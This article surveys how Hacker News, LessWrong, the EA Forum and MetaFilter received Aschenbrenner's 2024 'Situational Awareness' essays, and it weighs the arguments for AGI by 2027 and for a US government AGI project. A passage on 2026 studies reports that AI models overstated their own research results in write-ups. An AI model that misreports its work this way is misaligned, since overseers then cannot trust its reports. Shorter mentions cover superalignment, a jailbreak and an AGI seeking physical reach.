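# Hacker News reception of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" essays, June 2024

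## The essay series and the Hacker News thread

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the near future of artificial intelligence, came out on 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2027. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected the US government to end up running the effort to build it. Within a day or so, people were arguing about the essays on several discussion sites, including Hacker News, a link-sharing site that the start-up investor Y Combinator runs and that mainly programmers and founders read. They disagreed about the extrapolation to 2027, the race with China, and how much the author's own history should count.

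Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after he had left. In *Thoughts on Leopold Aschenbrenner's "situational awareness"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) recalls an April report that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. By late June, Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

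### What came out on 4 June

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, called the series a "book-sized manuscript", and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), put it at five chapters, 165 pages and 50,000 words. The series was available as a website with a page for each essay and as a single PDF, with a short preview on Twitter. Marginal Revolution's *Leopold Aschenbrenner on AGI, and security matters* (2024) linked to all three. The blog's co-author, the economist Tyler Cowen, had once advised Aschenbrenner to skip graduate school. On the same day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a four-and-a-half-hour interview with Aschenbrenner, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024).

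On the website, Aschenbrenner predicts that machines will outpace "many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026. The word "many" is missing from his PDF, updated 6 June.

Many readers reacted to the tone set in the introduction. Aschenbrenner estimated that a few hundred people, mainly at the AI labs and around San Francisco, had "situational awareness" of what was coming, and he counted himself among them. He called them the smartest people he had ever met. He wrote that they might turn out to be "an odd footnote in history", or they might be remembered like the atomic-age physicists Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. He said he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, and "SF-gossip".

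In Chapter I, "From GPT-4 to AGI", Aschenbrenner likened OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler, and argued that the trends behind that jump would produce another of the same size by the end of 2027. He measured the trends in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Two of the trends, more computation for training and better algorithms, multiply together into what he called effective compute. If a lab trains with ten times the computation and its algorithms are ten times as efficient, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two OOMs. The third trend is "unhobbling", his word for changes that release abilities a model already has, such as giving it tools, letting it reason step by step, or running it as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself.

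Aschenbrenner wrote that his forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." Each step up the graph's vertical axis is a tenfold increase, so a straight line means exponential growth. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, or S-curve, which eventually levels off at a ceiling but is very hard to distinguish from exponential growth in its early part.

In chapter II, "From AGI to Superintelligence", Aschenbrenner argued that AI progress would not stop at the human level. He said hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could do AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress, five orders of magnitude or more, in a year or less. This feedback is commonly called an intelligence explosion.

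Chapter III has four parts, each about a problem that would follow:

- "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" is about money and electricity. Aschenbrenner expected many trillions of dollars to go into chips, data centres and power before the decade was out, with American electricity production growing by tens of percent. For scale, he told Patel that the cluster of chips behind GPT-4 had cost around $500 million, so a trillion-dollar cluster would be some 2,000 times as expensive.
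- "Lock Down the Labs" is about spying. He wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and were in effect handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Those secrets included, or soon would, the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- "Superalignment" takes up the problem his old team had worked on. He considered reliable control of much smarter systems unsolved but solvable, and thought that things could easily go wrong in the rush of an intelligence explosion.
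- "The Free World Must Prevail" is about China, which he thought still had a chance in the race. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage.

Chapter IV, "The Project", is named after the government AGI programme that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027 or 2028. He favoured such a programme because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. Chapter V, "Parting Thoughts", is short and centres on the question "What if we're right?"

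Aschenbrenner announced the series on his blog, where he said that each essay should stand on its own but urged people to read them all. Few people are likely to have done so before commenting, since the full text takes more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute and most comments in a Hacker News discussion are posted in less than a day.

### How Hacker News works

Anyone with an account can submit a link. It lands on a page of new submissions that relatively few people look at, and it needs some early upvotes to reach the front page, which shows thirty stories. Rank there depends on votes and on age. A widely quoted early version of the formula is

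score = (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

The exponent gives age a lot of weight. A two-hour-old story with 100 points scores about 8. A day-old story would need nearly 2,900 points to rank equally, and hardly any story gets that many. So even a popular submission is usually off the front page by the next day.

User flags also affect a story's rank. The site's software lowers threads that look overheated, so a submission that starts an argument can fall faster than a dull one with the same number of votes. Moderators can change a title, merge duplicate threads, or raise or lower a story by hand.

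Each reply appears under the comment it answers. Votes and age also determine the order of comments, and because most people read from the top, one early, well-liked objection can attract half the discussion as replies. Only users with enough points can downvote comments. A comment's text fades as it loses votes, but only its author can see its score, so other readers can tell which comment ranks first but not whether five people liked it or two hundred.

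The thread is a limited guide to opinion because commenters choose whether to take part, most use pseudonyms, and those who reply often take up more of the discussion. Commenters tend to know software, but few could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, because few people anywhere had. By Aschenbrenner's estimate, nearly all of them were not among the people who understood what was happening in AI.

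### Item 40576324

The main thread on the essays, item 40576324, was probably submitted on 4 or 5 June. This estimate relies on Hacker News numbering its stories and comments in a single sequence. *DataFusion Comet* (2024), a blog's copy of the site's front-page feed, includes item 40535436, a link to a Washington Post article of 31 May. The Aschenbrenner thread comes about 41,000 items later, and the site was adding roughly ten thousand items a day that year.

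How well it did is harder to say. Morning, Hackers' *Today in HN* (2024), a daily email of thirty top stories, did not list the essays, any single chapter or the Patel interview on 4, 6 or 7 June, though the 4 June issue may well have gone out before Aschenbrenner published. Readers were still interested in AI that week. "Extracting concepts from GPT-4" was ninth on 7 June, and news of antitrust inquiries into Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI was tenth on 6 June. But a story that climbed on the afternoon of 4 June and faded during the 5th would be absent from all three morning lists, and given the ranking formula, even a successful story would be expected to follow roughly that path. The lists do make it unlikely that the essays held the front page for days.

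Searches of Hacker News mirrors have not found the thread's comments, title, submitter, points or comment total. So there is no count of comments for and against the essays, and any percentage given for the thread's hostility would be a guess.

The one description available comes from a hostile observer, who linked to the thread from a forum on Lemmy, a network of link-sharing sites. The poster compared the essays' arrival on Hacker News to something landing in a toilet, and wrote that some "promptfondlers" (an insult for people keen on chatbots) were defending the series but "most correctly identify the author as a kid who doesn't know shit."

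The word "correctly" shows that the poster agreed with the dismissive commenters, and others in the discussion were no more neutral. Somebody there quoted a person who had been using GPT-4o to get through Feynman's lectures on electromagnetism, and the response was a ten-dollar bet that he had never double-checked an answer. A reader with that attitude will notice and enjoy dismissive comments, and "most" could mean anything from a narrow majority to nearly everyone. The admission that the essays had defenders is more credible, since the poster had no reason to invent them. The thread seems to have contained both camps, and a reader could have come away thinking the dismissive one was larger. The poster reports the commenters' verdict on Aschenbrenner but not their reasons, so we can't tell from this description whether they had answered his argument or just disliked his age.

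### The same weeks elsewhere

LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed the risks of advanced AI for many years, covered the essays at length. The first link post appeared there on the evening of 4 June, San Francisco time, and drew 30 comments. A short response by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on those risks, drew 27 comments and scored 197 points, the highest score of any post on the subject that week. (LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users, so its points are not directly comparable with those on Hacker News.) The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted a collection of quotations that takes 37 minutes to read. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, by Joe Rogero, who had joined MIRI a few weeks earlier, covers the series in instalments, with his own opinions at the end of each. The five posts that appeared by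 7 June drew 69 comments in total, a modest number for such a widely discussed series.

The person who posted the link on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, called the series "really excellent" and well argued. The first objectors there agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's view of the technology but were alarmed by what he wanted to do about it; one summed up his safety plan as "duct tape and prayer". A self-described AI pessimist also posted a long rebuttal that rejected his view of the technology outright and complained of made-up charts in made-up units.

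Users of MetaFilter, an older community site with a general membership, discussed the essays late and were much ruder. The user chavenet posted *You can see the future first in San Francisco* (2024) in the early hours of 13 June. By half past seven that morning, the post had about two dozen comments, none of which endorsed the forecast. One of the first commenters wrote "Kool-Aid city," and another asked whether this was "the guy with the Dumb Graph". Several attacked Aschenbrenner's age and CV, and one complained about undefined acronyms and wondered whether CCP meant the Chinese Communist Party. If the Lemmy poster described Hacker News accurately, its thread was closer in tone to MetaFilter's than to anything on LessWrong, even though Hacker News readers had far more in common professionally with the people building the models.

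A one-line summary would also misrepresent the MetaFilter thread. Its most popular comment in those first hours, with 39 favourites against 18 for the runner-up, was a long guide to Patel's interviews with AI researchers rather than a put-down. Its author, the user Ryvar, thought that techniques then in development might soon replace a good share of office work, but that anything like the android Data from *Star Trek* would stay out of reach for decades. Ryvar also admitted to not having finished any of the interviews.

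## The dispute over extrapolating to AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner made his case for 2027 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of the series. Reduced to premises, it runs like this:

- Labs raise the computation that goes into training their best models by about half an OOM a year.
- Better algorithms add about another half an OOM a year.
- Unhobbling adds more again, though nobody can put an exact number on it.
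- The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from preschooler to smart high-schooler.
- A jump of the same size by the end of 2027 would plausibly give AGI.

Hacker News users had much the same argument at least twice after June 2024. In April 2025 they discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which AI reaches superintelligence by 2027. In May 2026 they discussed *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who had contributed to *AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The Hacker News objections below come from those two threads, so they show what some users thought of this kind of forecast, not how anyone responded to Aschenbrenner in 2024.

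### Four years of arithmetic

At those rates, compute and algorithms together multiply effective compute by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years, which is four orders of magnitude (OOMs). Aschenbrenner's headline figure was 100,000 times, or five OOMs. The extra OOM comes from compute. Given the clusters he expected labs to buy, he thought two more OOMs of compute were very likely by the end of 2027 and three were plausible. He expected one to three OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of two, so his overall range was three to six.

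| Effective compute over four years | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4, his estimate | 3.5–4 OOMs | 1–2 OOMs | 4.5–6 OOMs | 30,000–1,000,000 |
| To end of 2027, high compute | 3 | 2 | 5 | 100,000 |
| To end of 2027, trend rates | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| Trend compute, algorithms at half speed | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Trend compute, no algorithmic progress | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

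The straight lines alone therefore fall a little short of the jump they are supposed to repeat. At one OOM a year from the end of 2023, labs would reach 4.5 OOMs in mid-2028, or at the end of 2029 if algorithms improved at half the speed. That eighteen-month delay matters much more to a claim about 2027 than to one about the decade. The size of the earlier jump is also uncertain. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a newsletter post about reading the series with friends a year on, put the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 21,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs.

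The rate of algorithmic progress has the least data behind it. Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where researchers needed about half an order of magnitude less compute each year between 2012 and 2021 to get the same result. The research group Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, so he had to infer their progress from prices and published tweaks.

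The table doesn't include unhobbling. Aschenbrenner cited an Epoch AI survey in which techniques such as tools and scaffolding (code that lets a model plan, try and check its work) often improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times as much compute. He also cited results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the same GPT-4 base model's score on agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding.

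Aschenbrenner hoped for the largest gain from letting models think longer. In 2024 a model could use a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of coherent reasoning on a problem, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would equal months of thought and require four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more computation at the time of answering. In experiments on the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of such computation had replaced one OOM of training. If language models behaved like Hex programs, he estimated, the gain would equal roughly three OOMs of training, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This would more than cover the shortfall in the table, but it relied on a guess about research that nobody had yet published, not just on extending straight lines on a graph.

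### What the school years measure

One Hacker News user in 2026 could not tell what the vertical axis measured on METR's chart of AI progress, and doubted that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had twice the "intelligence/capability/whatever" of an OpenAI model a few months older. Others explained that the chart showed how long a task takes a person, so a doubling meant going from four-hour tasks to eight-hour ones. METR's measure at least has a unit, unlike Aschenbrenner's scale of school years.

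The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed this point in his newsletter the day after the series came out. Aschenbrenner's graph had effective compute on the left axis and school ages on the right, and Marcus (2024) wrote in *AGI by 2027?* that the double axis "presupposes its own conclusion." He said he would not hire GPT-4, even with a robot body, for most jobs that high-school students do, and he noted that good students enter science fairs with original ideas. In Lawfare, a national-security publication, Kannegieter added that a teenager can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief.

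Aschenbrenner had already called the comparison "difficult and flawed", and he pointed to exams on which GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-schoolers. He blamed most of the remaining unevenness on hobbling. That reply addresses some of the examples but doesn't justify the scale. Even if both labels are fair, nobody knows whether the distance from high-schooler to AI researcher equals the distance from preschooler to high-schooler, so a reader who accepts every number about compute still can't read "AGI" off the right-hand axis.

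In the *AI 2027* thread, a Hacker News user drew on experience hiring engineers to make a more useful version of the complaint, one that could be tested. This user thought that tasks that take weeks or months differ in kind from tasks that take hours, so a trend in task length might not extend from one to the other. Another user, an engineer, described projects that last a year and a half and involve half a dozen 1,000-page manuals that often conflict, where the skill lies in knowing which requirement to bend. The engineer said that a fresh graduate, as they had once been, would have failed at them.

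### Chips, power and data

One user in the 2026 Hacker News thread objected to the extrapolation on physical grounds. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had grown fifteenfold in three years, the user wrote, and its share price showed that investors did not expect a repeat. Chip factories had until recently been able to shift capacity to Nvidia from customers who paid less, but most of that spare capacity was gone, and no amount of money makes new factories "build themselves overnight."

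Aschenbrenner agreed that the growth could not last. In an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust", he put the practical limit on a training cluster at between $100 billion and $1 trillion, after which spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. He also expected chips to run out of easy gains from specialisation. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*, a LessWrong post, he considered electricity a more serious bottleneck than investment, but one that American natural gas could solve. That view has held up fairly well so far. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, reports six-year waits for large gas turbines and an order by Meta for ten gas plants to run a single planned site.

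Among possible shortages, Aschenbrenner worried most about data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public scrape of the web held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating data stops helping after about sixteen passes. Without a new method, he wrote, "we'd plateau." He expected labs to teach models to learn as people do from a hard textbook, by working problems, failing and trying again. His precedent was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

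Kannegieter thought this was faith that researchers would find a solution. He also questioned the AlphaGo precedent, because the speaker in the talk that Aschenbrenner cited had pointed out that most language tasks have no reward like winning a game. But researchers can build a reward for a large class of tasks. In 2026, a Hacker News user described a method in which a model writes a coding problem with an expected output and attempts a solution, then a computer runs the code and compares the results. Each check takes seconds, and a lab can generate millions of them. Mathematics allows something similar. There is no such check yet for judging a research idea, so Kannegieter's objection still applies to research, the job that the 2027 forecast is about.

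### More compute and new kinds of ability

A user near the top of the *AI 2027* thread wrote that language models "are still fundamentally next-token predictors" and that they still failed at longer tasks in mostly the same way as in 2023. Someone replied with Anthropic research in which its model Claude chose a rhyme several words ahead when writing verse. The discussion then turned to whether planning ahead is just a fancier kind of prediction and stayed on that question, although describing how a system produces output does not settle what it can produce.

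A year later another user stated a falsifiable version of the claim, that models had never gone obviously beyond interpolating their training data and wouldn't. Others in the thread pointed out that the number of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had proved had very recently gone from none to many. That autumn AI systems solved much more famous open problems, which count as "interpolating" only under a very loose definition of the word.

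Kannegieter argued in 2024 that models could not reason. His evidence included their failure at five-digit multiplication and their results on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best system scored 43% and people scored 84%. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026 on the successor test, ARC-AGI-2. Kannegieter also doubted that step-by-step reasoning would help much, since a model must still pick the right steps, but it has helped a great deal. His complaint about fabricated answers remains more valid, because the chance of an error grows over a long job. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

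Aschenbrenner answered these objections by pointing to past progress. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5% to 50% in a year, although the benchmark's designers had expected that scale alone would not be a practical way to do well on it. He added that ability on real tasks rises smoothly with compute, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph." That concession is awkward for his argument because, if researchers find the right graph after an ability has appeared, it is a weak guide to abilities that have not yet appeared.

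### When an S-curve shows

A reader commented under Marcus's post that "everything doubles all the time, until it doesn't." This is probably the most natural objection to any straight line on a logarithmic graph, and it is correct, but it is weaker than it seems.

Take a logistic curve with ceiling K. It can be written

L = K · x / (1 + x)

where x grows exponentially. Early on, x is tiny and L is nearly K · x, which is the matching exponential. Dividing one by the other gives

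L / (K · x) = 1 / (1 + x) = 1 − L/K

So the percentage by which the logistic curve falls below its exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling, 10% lower at 10%, and 50% lower at 50%.

Nobody could see a 10% shortfall in this data, because the estimate Aschenbrenner used for GPT-4's training compute ranged from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of five. A logistic curve doesn't fall a factor of five below its exponential until it reaches 80% of its ceiling. If the exponential grows tenfold a year, the logistic curve takes about nineteen months to go from 10% of the ceiling to 80%. Someone watching the graph could therefore have excellent grounds for seeing no slowdown when growth was only a year and a half from nearing the ceiling.

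The same arithmetic also weakens the sceptics' case. At that growth rate, a ceiling ten times as high delays the slowdown by only one year, but a curve far below its ceiling looks just like one that is about to flatten. Sceptics therefore can't infer a slowdown by 2027 from the existence of a ceiling unless they also know roughly how high it is. Aschenbrenner also accepted that there would be a slowdown, in the early 2030s, so he and the S-curve objectors disagreed about when it would happen.

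Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when a trend will level off. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander shows that United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten, and that energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. According to *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling*, a summary on the website RC Random Chaos, he also cites a Wharton paper that fitted an S-curve to METR's task-length data just before the next model came out. Alexander chose these examples, so they may not be representative.

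Several Hacker News users went beyond the objection that exponentials end, arguing that a long exponential is usually a stack of S-curves, each a different technology. In the history of air speed, for example, propellers gave way to jets. One user cited nails, whose cost fell by more than 90% through a run of inventions. The inventions stopped in the mid-twentieth century, and the price stopped falling. On this view, predicting further progress requires forecasting the next breakthrough, which is much harder than extending a line.

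Another user suggested that people who know nothing about a trend should assume they are seeing it at a random point in its life. There is then a 90% chance that it will last between 1/19 and 19 times as long as it already has. Aschenbrenner dated the half-OOM trend in compute back about fifteen years, so the rule would have given it an 81% chance of surviving from June 2024 to the end of 2027. Other commenters objected that the rule fails for anything with a built-in limit, since a person of 100 will not live to 200. Spending on compute has an obvious limit too. The 81% figure is still a reason to doubt that the S-curve alone made the trend unlikely to last three more years, but it applies only to the growth of compute, not to whether compute leads to AGI.

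### From the 2025 thread to the 2026 thread

The objections on Hacker News shifted over time. In April 2025, much of the argument was about what language models fundamentally are. Users also criticized the thin data, and one noted that METR's six-year trend rested largely on four points from before 2024. By May 2026, users argued more about how long progress would continue. One said that Opus 4.6 finished eight-hour tasks "all the time", and complained only that it now took minutes or hours instead of seconds.

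Sceptics in the later thread still saw diminishing returns, with models getting faster but no better at reasoning. One reply pointed out that a score out of 100 has to flatten as it nears 100, however much the models improve. Some users also discussed Alexander's reputation and whether he would admit it if he was wrong. Others still argued in 2026, much as before, that benchmarks measure something other than intelligence.

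### The forecast in December 2026

Writing in *Situational-awareness.ai, a brief writeup by Leopold Aschenbrenner* on OpenAI's developer forum in 2024, a sceptic promised to reconsider when models scored above "50% or so" on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. Few commenters anywhere named such a test. Scores were then in the teens. Another user warned that they had risen from under 1% to over 19% in a year, and that waiting for 50% might leave no time to react.

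That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on a vetted subset called SWE-bench Verified. Someone on the forum immediately asked what the run had cost and distrusted the subset because OpenAI had helped to make it. The sceptic had also suspected that models might overfit to the test, and this suspicion had some basis. Epoch AI (September 2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI itself abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many tests rejected correct answers. Scores had passed 50% long before then.

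Compute and algorithmic efficiency have roughly followed Aschenbrenner's trend lines. Nathan Delisle, who audited the numbers on LessWrong in June 2025, put xAI's Grok 3 about a third of an order of magnitude (OOM) above the compute trend and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a third to half an OOM below it. The largest single clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, while the forecast implied 300,000. He estimated algorithmic gains of 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year by spreading the gains since GPT-4 over 15 months, though GPT-4 was 27 months old by then. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, somewhat below the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner needed. Delisle could count only published methods, so the labs' true rate may well be higher.

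In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an EA Forum user graded eight of the essays' predictions in June 2026, with Claude doing much of the research. Three were on track, including the pace of effective compute and the surge in investment. One was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. "AGI by 2027" was among the open ones, because no AI had shown that it could do research from start to finish on its own. Revenue was behind the rate of $100 billion a year that Aschenbrenner had sketched for mid-2026, with the highest count that spring at $60 billion.

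Dubach gives Aschenbrenner the most credit for his predictions about thinking time. Three months after the series appeared, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The best score on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions that Aschenbrenner expected models to master within a generation or two, rose from about 60% to 94.3%. Marcus had complained in 2024 that no model since GPT-4 had made a comparable leap, and he was partly right about base models, since GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. AGI Friday therefore asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump arrived on time but came entirely from unhobbling. He would be right about the date and one of his three trends, but the graph of effective compute, the most persuasive part of his case, would deserve less of the credit.

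The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of ability, combines many benchmarks and shows no flattening. Its top score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. For the reasons above, this is weak evidence about 2028 but good evidence that people who expected flattening by now were wrong.

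Aschenbrenner defined AGI as AI that can do an AI researcher's job, and two studies from the second half of 2026 tested models on that kind of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

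Both tests gave the AI a number to improve. The Anthropic agents worked on failures that people had already described well, while Epoch's models had to come up with a new training idea, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would require. His forecast has about thirteen months left. On this evidence, AI can already do a good part of the engineer's job and some of the researcher's, but it would have to get much better at inventing methods to do all of the researcher's job by the end of 2027.

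## The dispute over racing China and a national AGI project

In *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China and that private labs can't be trusted to get it there. Several critics accepted his forecast of AGI by 2027 but rejected both claims.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner expected billions of automated scientists to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

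The two comparisons are consistent, because a century of progress in ten years means ten years of progress per calendar year, so a country two or three years ahead would have roughly the coalition's advantage. But Aschenbrenner also wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. At that rate, a two-month lead equals only 20 months of ordinary progress, and an army doesn't collapse just because its equipment is 20 months old. The claim about months requires either a much faster intelligence explosion or something like superhuman hacking, which could work before anyone had built new hardware. He thought both were plausible.

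Aschenbrenner even thought the country leading in AI could disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. This is the most speculative step in his argument, since a defender needs only a few surviving warheads to retaliate. The prospect of being disarmed also makes leading more dangerous, and Aschenbrenner conceded in a footnote that countries falling behind would have a big incentive to attack the leader's data centres while they still could.

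Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, but thought China could afford this because chips are only 50–60% of a data centre's cost. He considered electricity more important, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Better algorithms might give the United States the equivalent of a cluster ten or even a hundred times as big, but he thought a spy could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. If a spy also stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, China would not have to train one itself.

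The lead was also part of his safety plan, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stay in front even if its researchers needed to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could secretly break out and win everything. He argued that Cold War arms control had been stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. He wanted a deal with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. Under that deal, China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

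### The Project as forecast and as advice

Aschenbrenner wrote that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government would take charge whether or not anyone liked it. But the chapter also gives a lot of advice.

| | What he expected | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Under way between late 2026 and 2028 | As early as possible |
| Labs | A more or less voluntary merger; a few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Much tighter security at once |
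| Money | Trillions from Congress for chips and power | Clusters on American soil |
| Oversight | Some role for Congress | Senate confirmation of key officials |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies | A pact like the wartime Anglo-American agreement on the atomic bomb |
| China | An all-out effort, including spying on the labs | A deal once the United States is clearly winning |

Aschenbrenner did not predict literal nationalisation. He suggested that the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture. That is sensible, but it makes the forecast hard to judge, because a large enough defence contract might count as fulfilling it.

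Aschenbrenner favored a national AGI project partly because of spying. He thought that if Chinese intelligence made stealing model weights its top priority, no private company could keep them safe without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies would struggle to slow down together. He admitted he was not confident the government would be competent either.

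Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's point about spying without supporting a government AGI programme, since government guards and vetting would not require one. The essayist Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, thought some of the proposals for better lab security looked like easy improvements, but noted that Aschenbrenner's argument went much further. The case for a government programme depends on his claim about who should be in command, and so on some trust in the government of the day.

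### Hacker News users on the state and the race

Hacker News users debated several of these premises in later threads, though not in reply to Aschenbrenner. In May 2026, a user submitted the first version of Dubach's scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, but the submission received one point and no comments.

One user in the 2025 thread on *AI 2027* agreed that China can outbuild the United States, because they thought American politics and local opposition to construction could not change quickly enough. The user added that an AGI would itself prefer whichever power could expand its physical reach fastest, which goes well beyond anything in Aschenbrenner's chapter.

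Another commenter, alephnerd, disputed the premise that governments would soon take AGI seriously enough to start The Project. Writing no earlier than autumn 2025, alephnerd said that "no one is actually seriously thinking about AGI in the near future" in national security. According to alephnerd, officials wanted AI to save analysts' time, tell birds from drones, and run on small, cheap hardware.

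By far the biggest discussion came in June 2026, after the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone. Anthropic said the only detailed evidence it had received concerned a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that had turned up minor, already known software flaws. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process and on technical grounds.

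The thread on Anthropic's statement had 3,059 points and 2,220 comments by 14 June. According to Hacker News Reader (2026), a site that publishes machine-written summaries, most commenters thought the order was political, too broad, or partly Anthropic's own fault. Many read it as retaliation against a company the administration disliked. These commenters saw little restraint in this one order, which is an objection to Aschenbrenner's claim about command. He had praised the courts, laws and norms that had restrained American power for centuries.

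Some feared that only governments, approved companies and the rich would be able to use the best models. Others recommended Chinese models or open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, as insurance against the next order, though they conceded that these trailed the best American models. If many foreign customers followed this advice, American controls would send business to the rival they were meant to hold back. Fewer users supported the order. Some who had tried Fable 5 said it was clearly better than its competitors, which at least countered the complaint that there was nothing special to control.

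Hacker News Reader also reports that many commenters argued Anthropic had provided the pretext by talking so much about the dangers of frontier models. Aschenbrenner's critics on other sites had made much the same argument about him two years earlier.

### Whether writing about a race helps to start one

An early commenter on the EA Forum's link to the series warned that "maps pull the territory." In July, Deogin (2024) developed the idea at length in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the same forum that scored 238 points. Deogin used securitisation theory, which studies how people turn an issue into a security issue by describing it as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Such a description is "performative", meaning that if officials believe it, they act in ways that make it true.

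The essay draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers handled threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears argued that they failed to remove those threats when a narrative about protecting the nation prevailed over one about protecting humanity. The national narrative favours military force and deterrence, while the humanity narrative gives rivals a reason for mutual restraint. Deogin thought Aschenbrenner was telling the national narrative and making the dangerous world he described more likely.

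The self-described AI pessimist who posted a long rebuttal on the EA Forum also posted a summary on LessWrong, *Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*. It called the series "propaganda-esque" and nationalistic. The writer did not suspect malice, but worried that such language made it easier to dismiss whatever Aschenbrenner had right. A reply on LessWrong objected that the post did not engage with the substance of his argument. The objection is fair, because a nationalistic tone has no bearing on whether China can steal the weights. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in *Situational-awareness.ai, a brief writeup by Leopold Aschenbrenner* made the complaint in one word, "xenophobia".

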